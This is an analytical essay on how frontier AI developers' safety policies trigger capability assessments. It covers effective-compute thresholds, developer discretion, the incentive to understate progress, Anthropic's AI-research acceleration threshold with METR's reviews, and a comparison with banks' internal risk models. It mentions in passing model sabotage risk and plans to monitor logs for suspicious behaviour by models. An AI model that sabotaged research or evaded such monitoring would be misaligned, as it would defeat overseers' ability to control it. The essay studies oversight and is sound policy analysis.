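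But the longer interval also gave K more influence. With six months between scheduled tests, effective compute has to grow only 16-fold a year for the fourfold trigger to come first. The published estimates cited above are 3- to 60-fold a year for efficiency growth and four- to fivefold for growth in pre-training compute, which implies that effective compute grows 12- to 300-fold a year. Under version 1.0, the scheduled test would nearly always have come first if progress was smooth. Under version 2.0, the fourfold trigger would usually have come first, and it depended on a figure that Anthropic measured privately.

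Version 2.0 also dropped the sixfold buffer. Anthropic replaced it with a requirement to estimate informally how further training and research would affect test results, reasoning that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to specify an exact buffer. That is probably true, and a precise figure with little evidence behind it can give false comfort. But without a stated buffer, nobody could work out how large an error in K the policy could tolerate.

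By version 2.2 (May 2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly required the company to check whether each model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had a comprehensive assessment. A model met this standard if it had at least four times as much effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. If it met neither condition, no further testing was necessary.

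Under this wording, the baseline moves forward only when Anthropic completes an assessment, so the company could not avoid one through a long series of small steps, as Tarn did by comparing each model with its predecessor. The overtraining problem could still arise if the last assessed model was overtrained and Anthropic measured by raw compute.

The metric was still imprecise. Anthropic now defined K by how much a pretrained model's performance had improved on relevant tasks. It planned to combine results from several datasets, such as coding and science, but did not give the weights, and the choice of weights alone can put K above or below 4. In a footnote, it called the method an open research question and said it might replace effective compute with a similar metric.

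The footnote is candid, and a developer that learns of a better measure should use it. But the footnote also allowed Anthropic to change the measure after seeing an inconvenient result without breaking the policy, and it did not require Anthropic to publish the old and new figures side by side.

Because K now described pretrained models, gains from later training counted only through the six-month rule. Anthropic said it had no metric for estimating those gains more precisely. The rule was a reasonable stopgap, but six months of reinforcement learning could change a model a great deal.

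Version 2.2 also applied this metric in a stricter rule. If a model needed ASL-3 security that Anthropic could not yet provide, the company would not train another model of comparable or greater capability, defined as a K of 1 or more relative to the first. It would monitor K during pre-training and pause if the new model reached that level. A reading of K that was slightly too low would have let the training run continue, and that is worth far more to a developer than avoiding a round of tests.

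The Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, could order a comprehensive assessment even when a model met neither condition. The officer also made the final decision on its results with the chief executive. McCandlish held the post while he was chief technology officer, and Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over in October 2024. Both understood the measurements far better than an outside appointee would have, but they were also senior leaders of a company that wanted to release its models.

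### "Significantly more capable"

Anthropic removed the fourfold trigger when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a model that it determines is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly.

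Anthropic does not explain in the changelog why it dropped the factor of four, and refers readers to a separate announcement for the reasoning behind the rewrite. Elsewhere in the policy, it gives broader reasons, saying that lists of specific controls had proved too rigid and that it felt unable to specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had crossed a threshold. It also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument is about the burden of safety measures rather than how to measure progress, but it also explains why a developer might not want to cross a threshold alone.

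Anthropic decides everything the wording leaves open, including what counts as significant and which evidence to use. The baseline is still cumulative, because small releases do not raise it until Anthropic has analysed one of them. But a system card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, can now count as an analysis, whereas in version 2.2 only a comprehensive assessment could move the baseline.

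Regular Risk Reports limit what Anthropic could gain from a low estimate for a released model, because they cover all released models, however much they have improved. A report may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after the date it describes could wait about seven months for the next one. Calling the model a minor improvement could therefore delay its coverage by at most about seven months.

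A Risk Report has to include an internal model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose certain risks, such as sabotage by the model or automated AI research, that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically qualifies. The company must also publish an analysis between reports within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. Because the 30 days start with that determination rather than with the model's first use, a slow decision postpones the deadline. If Anthropic finds that a model doing substantial research under human direction does not pose significantly greater risks, it could leave the model out of the reports altogether.

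### OpenAI's twofold rule and Google's sixfold rule

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) committed the company to run evaluations as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including with every increase in effective compute of more than twofold and every "major algorithmic breakthrough". It did not define effective compute or name a baseline. Including breakthroughs was useful because it covered advances that a compute-based measure might miss, but OpenAI would also decide what counted as major.

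Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. Google wrote that it was "aiming" to evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It defined effective compute as a measure of performance that combines model size, data, algorithms and compute, and estimated that a sixfold increase would correspond to a model about 2 to 2.5 times as large. Its tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute away from a dangerous level.

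Google's sixfold buffer and sixfold testing interval leave no margin for measurement error in the worst case. If a model came just short of setting off the tests and Google then measured the next gain even slightly too low, the model could reach the dangerous level before the next round. The first version of Anthropic's policy left enough margin for a measurement that was a third too low.

The size of the trigger also affects how much a developer would have to understate its figure to avoid it. Suppose a new model has a K of 5. A developer with a fourfold trigger could avoid it by reporting a figure just over 20% too low. With a twofold trigger, the figure would have to be just over 60% too low, which is much harder to achieve through defensible choices. A sixfold trigger would not apply even if the developer reported K accurately. Lower triggers are harder to evade, but they require more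 frequent testing, which Anthropic found unworkable.

Google dropped the sixfold rule in version 2.0 of its framework, published on 4 February 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) said instead that it intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly", along with any that might show an exceptional increase in capabilities. The company had aimed to put the framework into practice by early 2025, so the rule may have had little or no time in operation.

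Google's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, except for some low-risk releases, such as those to a small group of testers. Google compares later versions of the model with the last version it fully assessed, which guards against small improvements adding up unassessed, as version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy did. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version is materially better and Google believes the improvement could undermine its earlier case that the risks were acceptable. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

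OpenAI dropped its numerical trigger in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a dangerous capability that existing safeguards do not address. Examples include every frontier model OpenAI plans to release and any system of AI agents, even an internal one, that substantially advances the frontier. An internal Safety Advisory Group decides unclear cases, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can make decisions without it.

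OpenAI announced the new version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), where it promised clearer guidance on how it evaluates models. The announcement's list of twelve key changes does not mention the twofold rule. OpenAI may have left it out only because it thought the rule unimportant, since the old framework already promised tests as often as necessary. But that promise included testing during training, which OpenAI now does if its forecasts suggest that a model could be dangerous before release.

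*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early outside critique, called the new structure more sensible but argued that the document was not much of a commitment because OpenAI did not say how confident it had to be in its safeguards. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

### Judgement instead of a number

Once no obligation depends on K, a developer has no reason to report a low value. It still has reason to avoid the cost of the assessment, the delay and the stronger security, and it can avoid or postpone some of these by finding that a model is not "significantly" more capable or that an improvement is not "material".

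A finding about whether an improvement is significant is harder to dispute than a number. A reviewer with the right data could recalculate K, but no calculation can show significance, and two neutral reviewers could easily disagree. In practice, outsiders may lose less than this suggests, because Anthropic's statement about Claude 3.5 Sonnet contained no number to check. The fourfold rule gave them a precise threshold but no measurement to compare with it.

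Fixed numbers can also exempt a developer from looking further. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an early comment on OpenAI's first framework, including its twofold rule, warned that a company that treats safety requirements as boxes to tick can easily satisfy them and remove their value. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a K below 4 and less than six months of later improvements, would have needed no further testing. Under version 3.4, Anthropic would have to argue that a model that solved 64% of its coding problems, up from 38%, was not significantly more capable, which would be awkward while it was advertising the improvement to customers.

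Companies do sometimes use their judgement to reach conclusions against their own interests. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI announced that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its upcoming model Astra. Its framework requires it to halt further development of a model that reaches the critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards, so the company had a strong reason to find otherwise. This is good evidence that developers do not always use discretion in their own favour. However, it is only one case, and customers and security researchers would soon have noticed such capabilities after release. They would be much less likely to notice an efficiency gain that a developer used only in its own research.

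The strongest rules in the current policies are triggered by dates and releases rather than by numerical thresholds or qualitative terms. Anthropic has to publish a report at least every six months, and Google has to assess a new frontier model before its first general release. A developer could break either kind of rule but would have trouble hiding it. Most of the remaining discretion concerns updates to existing models and models that stay inside the company. Internal models often have no release date to trigger an assessment and no advertising to contradict a low estimate, so dropping the numerical thresholds has widened discretion most for these models, which are also the hardest for outsiders to observe.

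## Anthropic's threshold for a doubling in the rate of AI progress

The policy that replaced Anthropic's fourfold trigger still contains one threshold that depends on measured progress. Anthropic can cross it if its models are improving twice as fast as they used to and AI's own contribution to research plausibly explains much of the difference. Anthropic measures the speed, picks the earlier period for comparison and decides how much of the speedup to attribute to AI. In April 2026 it found that it had not crossed the threshold. METR later spent eleven weeks examining the company's data and estimated that the rate of progress there had roughly doubled. A few days after that estimate, in November, Anthropic found that it had crossed the threshold.

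### What has to double

The threshold is concerned with a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, which then speeds up development further. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the threshold is crossed if the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress, probably because of automated research.

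Anthropic finds a dramatic acceleration only if it observes or expects progress at double the rate it would expect if AI contributed little to research. The new rate must also be double the fastest rate the company sustained for at least three model generations, before AI contributed much. And automation, rather than more staff, more compute or general productivity, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend, if it continued, would probably accelerate progress further.

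Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute grows threefold in a normal year and algorithmic efficiency also grows threefold, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two such years multiply to 81, so a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. An 18-fold gain might sound like a doubling of ninefold, but it is only 1.3 times the normal rate. The ratio between two rates is

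ratio = log(new yearly gain) / log(old yearly gain)

By this formula, a 60-fold year is 1.86 times the ninefold rate, and a 76-fold year is 1.97 times.

Whether Anthropic crosses the threshold depends on its estimate of the earlier rate as much as the new one. If it put its best earlier rate at tenfold a year, it would need a 100-fold year to cross, and an 81-fold year would count as only a 1.9-fold increase in the rate. Under the fourfold trigger, a developer could postpone its obligation by reporting a small gain for its new model. Under Anthropic's threshold, it could also do so by reporting a large gain for its old models, or by crediting its staff with gains that AI helped to make. The policy does not specify how sure Anthropic must be that the rate has doubled, so an estimate of 1.9 with a margin of error that runs well past 2 could count either way.

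### What crossing the threshold requires

If the threshold is crossed, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious research into security against the world's best-resourced attackers, but it is not obliged to stop development. It also plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It would systematically assess its models' alignment and test its safeguards more effectively than its outside bug hunters do. Anthropic would report on this work in its Risk Reports, which at least one independent expert would review.

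The policy separately describes what every frontier developer should be able to show at this point. For example, a developer should have a strong argument that even malicious employees with full access would get no significant help from its systems in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to meeting these recommendations alone.

Anthropic's promises to delay development depend on its competitors. If it has, or is about to have, a model past the threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else is close, it promises to hold back development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk. It makes a similar promise if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. The first promise is unlikely to apply soon, because OpenAI and Google are releasing models of similar strength.

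These terms weaken the incentive to understate compared with version 2.2, under which a high reading of K could have stopped a training run. A finding that the company had crossed the threshold would still bring outside scrutiny and alarm, but it could also please investors. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed.

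### The Mythos Preview assessment

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in its April 2026 *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company gave it only to selected partners. It based the measurement on the capability scale that Ho and colleagues developed and Epoch AI publishes as the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale uses item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so a model can get a score even if it has taken only some of the tests. Anthropic's version, the AECI, covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal.

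To measure the speed of progress, Anthropic plotted its models' scores over time, including only models that had beaten its previous best score. It fitted one straight line to the scores before a breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then calculated the slope ratio. It did this using each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

Such a wide range is easy to get from a handful of points. Suppose five record-setting models from Tarn, the invented developer, score 100, 110, 115, 122 and 132, and come out after 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.25 years. Joining the end points of each period with straight lines gives these results:

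| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model | 10 | 17.6 | 1.8 |
| Third model | 10 | 22.7 | 2.3 |
| Fourth model | 11 | 40 | 3.6 |

Every row uses the same scores. A later breakpoint gives the newest model more influence, so a company could choose the earliest breakpoint and report 1.8. Anthropic published its whole range. It also disclosed that most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made the model's score uncertain, and that another reasonable set of benchmarks could have made the model look stronger or weaker.

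The measurement therefore did not rule out a doubling. Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up, but it gave four arguments that AI had not caused the speedup or had not contributed enough to meet the threshold.

Anthropic's most direct evidence was that it could trace the gains to specific advances by human researchers. It interviewed the people involved, who said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic acknowledged that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the advances were sensitive, but it gave external reviewers more detail. Interviews are not ideal evidence, because researchers have a personal reason to see a breakthrough as their own. But METR, which later saw much more of the company's data, also concluded that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Much of the research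 behind Mythos Preview probably dates from around that time, since Anthropic's staff began using an early version of the model on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic also argued that the slope is a lagging measure. A jump at Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, which only earlier models could have sped up. The effect of Mythos Preview itself would appear in its successors. This is true, but the same argument would excuse every new model, because by the time a model's contribution is visible in its successors, the company is assessing a different model. Anthropic can avoid this problem only by forecasting each model's effect, which the word "expect" in the policy's phrase "observe or expect" covers.

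Anthropic's technical staff also estimated how much more productive Mythos Preview made them compared with using no AI, and the geometric mean of their estimates was about fourfold. Anthropic reasoned that overall progress speeds up much less than individual work, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale. It estimated that a fourfold productivity gain less than doubled the overall rate of progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

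Finally, staff made several early claims that Mythos Preview had independently produced a major research result. When Anthropic followed these up, each contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic conceded that it had followed up only the positive claims. Anthropic could correct exaggerated contributions this way, but not find ones that nobody had noticed.

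Anthropic based the finding mainly on its daily experience that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones, rather than on any of these four. This was a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, and Anthropic admitted that the basis for it was hard to show to anyone else. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

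In May 2026, METR published a review that raised concerns about similar evidence in the automated research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, which covered an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk was very low but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to show this. The staff survey was small and its answer options were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

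### The July revision

Before July 2026, the policy did not settle what should happen if AI was only keeping progress from slowing down. Suppose a company's effective compute grew ninefold a year before AI helped with its research. The easy ideas then run out, and its researchers would manage only threefold a year by themselves, but with AI's help they still manage ninefold. The rate has doubled relative to the counterfactual baseline, which is what would have happened without AI, because growing ninefold in a year means growing threefold twice (3 × 3 = 9). The rate is unchanged relative to the historical baseline.

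Anthropic decided that this company would not have crossed the threshold. Version 3.4 requires a doubling against both baselines, so the company would have to meet the higher requirement, an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic reasons that a steady rate of progress may well stay steady if AI's contribution keeps offsetting everything that slows progress. It wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system speeds up the creation of a better one, and it admits that this has been difficult to define in measurable terms.

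The change has a practical merit that Anthropic does not mention, which is that the company can calculate its past rate of progress from scores, while nobody can observe how fast it would have progressed without AI. A developer that wanted to stay below a purely counterfactual threshold could argue that its staff would have done nearly as well alone. On the other hand, AI is responsible for half the progress in the ninefold example, and such a company already depends heavily on research that its staff may not fully understand. Anyone who worries mainly about that dependence would want this case to meet the threshold.

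Anthropic put the revision into effect on 8 July, a week before the date its next Risk Report would cover. The timing probably didn't determine whether Anthropic met the threshold, though it could invite suspicion. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company did not believe in August that its research was moving twice as fast as it would have without AI. On that estimate, it was below the threshold whichever baseline it used.

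### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

By the time Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) on August 14, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into the company's products. A security writer's commentary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less conviction, because its models had become too capable for its best tests.

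The public version of the report stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that the overall factor was plausibly above 2. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

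In the ninefold example, a factor of 1.97 means a 76-fold gain in a year, and the threshold factor of 2 means an 81-fold gain. Few measurements of AI progress are precise enough to tell these apart. A reader of the public sentence could easily have assumed the factor was 1.3 or 1.5.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR added that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it in July.

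Anthropic told the public more than it had to. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz started out sceptical of these reports but came to credit the company with revealing a lot of new information, some of it alarming. He approved only if Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

### METR's estimate from inside the company

On the same day as its review, METR published a much larger study of how fast Anthropic was progressing. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, interviewing around fifteen Anthropic employees and examining data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic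 could refuse individual requests for data.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and checkable results. A speedup closer to 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them.

The public part of the evidence was again the AECI. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa explains, this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, most of which fitted the data about equally well. If Anthropic's old rate was ninefold a year, that range would put the new rate between 11-fold and nearly 600-fold a year.

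When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less finely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Earlier figures that were too low would exaggerate the acceleration by making the later rise look steeper.

Unreleased models also affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged pace. An earlier Anthropic system card estimated the acceleration at a factor of about 1.7, and recent internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. METR dated each internal model by the day most employees could use it, so a strong model counts even if the company never releases it.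 Outsiders without this data had guessed much lower. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas because AI did the setup.

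In informal Slack polls, the company's staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, up from about 4 in the April survey. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Their implications for overall progress depend on how individual speedups convert into faster progress overall. Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had no part in the study and wrote in a personal capacity, works through one such conversion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

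If training compute keeps growing at its old pace, all the extra growth in effective compute has to come from algorithmic efficiency. In Anthropic's example, effective compute rises 81-fold in a year while training compute rises threefold, so efficiency has to rise 27-fold. That is three years of progress at the old rate of threefold a year. Cotra uses a range of two to three times the old rate. Finding these improvements takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the speed of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she raises the estimate to about ten times.

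Anthropic had estimated in April that doubling the rate of progress would take about a 40-fold gain in productivity. If overall progress rises with a fixed power of productivity, the 12-fold gain in the polls implies a speed-up of about 1.6 on Anthropic's estimate and 2.1 on Cotra's. A company could survey its staff honestly, publish the answers and still be above or below the threshold depending on which estimate it used. Anthropic has not published how it derived the April estimate, so outsiders cannot check whether it was a better model of research or just a more convenient one.

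METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. Sam McCandlish, who was by then Responsible Scaling Officer again, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of its conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much.

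His defence of the redactions is stronger than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets, because details of how to speed up AI research could help other companies enter the same feedback loop. But the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, as METR pointed out. Even those who saw the redacted material could plausibly interpret it in several ways.

### From "may imminently meet" to "met"

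Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and US law requires a company to describe its business and risks to investors before it does so. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it twice within about two weeks. Zinner compares the three versions.

In the original version, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, the company added that this had already occurred, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the doubling threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. It also deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

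The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, stated that Anthropic did not believe the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents are a day apart. Zinner observes that both can be correct, because the card assesses one model while the filing describes where the company expects its research to go.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 11 November, accepts the card's conclusions about biological weapons and, tentatively, about misaligned models, but rejects its finding on automated research. Mowshowitz headed that part of the post "We Are Being Gaslit Here" and pointed to METR's estimate of 1.9 from a few days before. More generally, he complains that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by feel whether a new model has crossed a threshold, though he thinks most of these decisions turn out well. Cotra had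 similarly concluded on 6 November, from METR's study and Anthropic's policy, that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

The case for the company is that 1.9 is below the threshold of 2, that the plausible range started not far above 1, and that a single model's contribution to research takes months to become visible. The critics have the stronger argument about the policy's wording. The acceleration test concerns the pace of progress, regardless of which model caused it. An expected doubling also counts, so a company that expects one has crossed the threshold even if its newest model contributed little. Anthropic took this view in its own filing a day after the card. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether the threshold applies to a model or a company.

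That distinction affects when outside review is required. Version 3.4 requires a review when a Risk Report has significant redactions and covers a "highly capable" model, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern Anthropic, asks for one. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its models has, a review may be required only if the trust asks for one. The separate plan for Risk Reports with an independent reviewer would still cover the company, but Anthropic describes it in less detail and presents it as a plan, not a requirement.

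### Evidence for and against understatement

The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is the closest thing to a documented understatement in these events. METR, a nearly neutral measurer, had seen the private figures and thought that the public version understated the acceleration. The sentence was true, but it left out how close the estimate was to 2 and Anthropic's own view that the real factor could be higher. Those omissions fit the definition of understatement but do not establish intent. Anthropic gave METR the private report and let it publish the figure of 1.97, which is evidence against an intent to hide it.

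The miscounted survey answer also made AI look less capable. But this seems more likely to have been a careless mistake than a deliberate one, since only one answer was miscounted and METR expected Anthropic to correct the public report.

Other decisions went against the company's interest in a low reading. Anthropic published a slope ratio as high as 4.3 when it could have used a method with a less striking result. It gave METR more access than the evaluators expected. It also declared the threshold met while METR's main estimate from the AECI was still below 2, though it could have cited that estimate and waited. This last decision is weaker evidence of how Anthropic behaves in general, because the company faced legal liability for what it told investors, many of whom would welcome faster progress. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on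 its policy page.

Anthropic's sequence of reports, from "no" to "not yet" to "imminently" to "yes", would fit either a company steadily approaching the threshold or one that had crossed it months earlier and was slow to admit it. Telling these apart would require the internal estimates from each date, and METR's comparison for July is the only public one. It suggests that Anthropic was at or very near the threshold about four months before it announced that it had crossed. For April, the decisive evidence about who made the advances remains private. For November, Zinner notes that METR listed forecasts for future models among Anthropic's redactions, so outsiders cannot examine the expectations behind the company's finding either.

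Honest error is another possibility, since the company admitted that it had missed an earlier acceleration. The speed-up in late 2025 is an obvious candidate for such an error, because a trend in benchmark scores becomes visible only after several models. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators like this. A measurement that always lags will be too low whenever progress is speeding up, even if nobody intends it to be.

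On 20 November, METR published a study of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. A study of public models alone cannot show whether AI has doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, because that depends on the company's internal models and how its researchers work. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027, and its policy requires the report to state whether the company believes it has crossed the threshold.

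## Banks that calculate their own risk

Few people outside Anthropic can check whether its estimates were too low at any given date. Banking has a longer and more open record. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let large banks calculate some of their own risks, and a bank that calculates a lower risk needs less capital. Borrowers later repay or default, and trading desks make or lose money every day, so researchers can compare the risks banks reported with what happened.

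### Why regulators allow internal models

A bank's capital is the money its shareholders have put in, plus the profit it has retained. When loans go bad, capital absorbs the losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. Banks usually find capital a costly source of funding. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) explains that deposit insurance and the prospect of a bailout also encourage banks to take more risk than is good for society, so regulators set a minimum amount of capital.

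A bank's minimum capital is a percentage of its risk-weighted assets, which are the sum of each asset's value multiplied by a weight that reflects its risk. At a requirement of 8%, a bank needs €8 million of capital for a €100 million loan with a weight of 100%, or €4 million if the weight is 50%.

The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, introduced these weights in 1988. It set only a few fixed weights and gave nearly all loans to companies a weight of 100%. A bank therefore needed as much capital for a loan to a sound manufacturer as for one to a struggling manufacturer, but it could charge more interest on the second, which gave it an incentive to choose the riskier loan.

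Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, was meant to fix this by letting banks use internal models. An internal model is a bank's own statistical model, approved by its supervisor, for calculating its risk or required capital. Behn and colleagues compare the idea to making polluters pay, because a bank needs more capital for riskier loans. Banks also know their borrowers better than any regulator.

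For each borrower, the model estimates the probability of default within a year, and a standard formula turns this probability into a risk weight. Among the German loans that Behn and colleagues studied, the median estimate was 0.38%, which requires the bank to hold €5.19 million of capital for an unsecured loan of €100 million. If the correct figure were 0.54%, the bank would need €6.09 million. Nobody could tell from a single loan which probability was correct, but the lower one lets the bank hold €900,000 less capital.

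Trading desks use a different measure, value at risk (VaR), which is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small, stated share of days. If a desk has a one-day VaR of $50 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on about one trading day in 100. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) describes how this becomes a capital requirement. The bank scales the figure up to ten days, typically by multiplying it by the square root of 10, and then multiplies the result by at least three. With a multiplier of three, the desk needs about $474 million of capital, but it would need only about $237 million if its model halved the VaR.

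Banks also use VaR to limit how much risk their own traders can take. A trading unit that exceeds its limit is supposed to reduce its positions or get permission to keep them, so the limit works much like a trigger.

### JPMorgan's new model

In January 2012, a trading unit at JPMorgan Chase was over its value-at-risk (VaR) limit. It adopted a new model that cut its measured risk in half. A US Senate subcommittee reconstructed the events in a March 2013 report.

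The unit, the Chief Investment Office, invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. One of its portfolios held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In mid-January, this portfolio pushed the unit and the whole bank over their VaR limits. The bank exceeded its $125 million limit for four days in a row. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase to $140 million while the unit waited for its new model.

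The model took effect on 27 January. The unit's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million overnight, which ended the breach and left room for more trading. Over the first three months of 2012, the traders expanded the portfolio from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value.

An analyst in the unit had designed the model, and a separate group at the bank had to approve it. That group approved it based on limited testing, on the understanding that the unit would automate the calculation, but the unit's staff kept copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. The bank's main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, received notice of the breach and of the new model but did not ask why the measured risk had fallen so far.

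Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that the bank found an error in a spreadsheet formula had lowered the VaR. To calculate how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the difference between the new and old rates by their average, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the correct relative change is 10/105, or 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would have given 10/210, or 4.8%. The sum is twice the average, so the error halved every change calculated this way and made prices look less volatile than they were. The bank could not tell how much of the fall in VaR came from this error and how much from the intended changes to the model.

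On 10 May, the bank withdrew the model and went back to the old one. It restated the unit's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The portfolio eventually lost about $6.2 billion.

That loss came from the trades, not the new model, though the model removed one obstacle to making the positions larger. There were warnings besides VaR, as the unit breached its various risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year.

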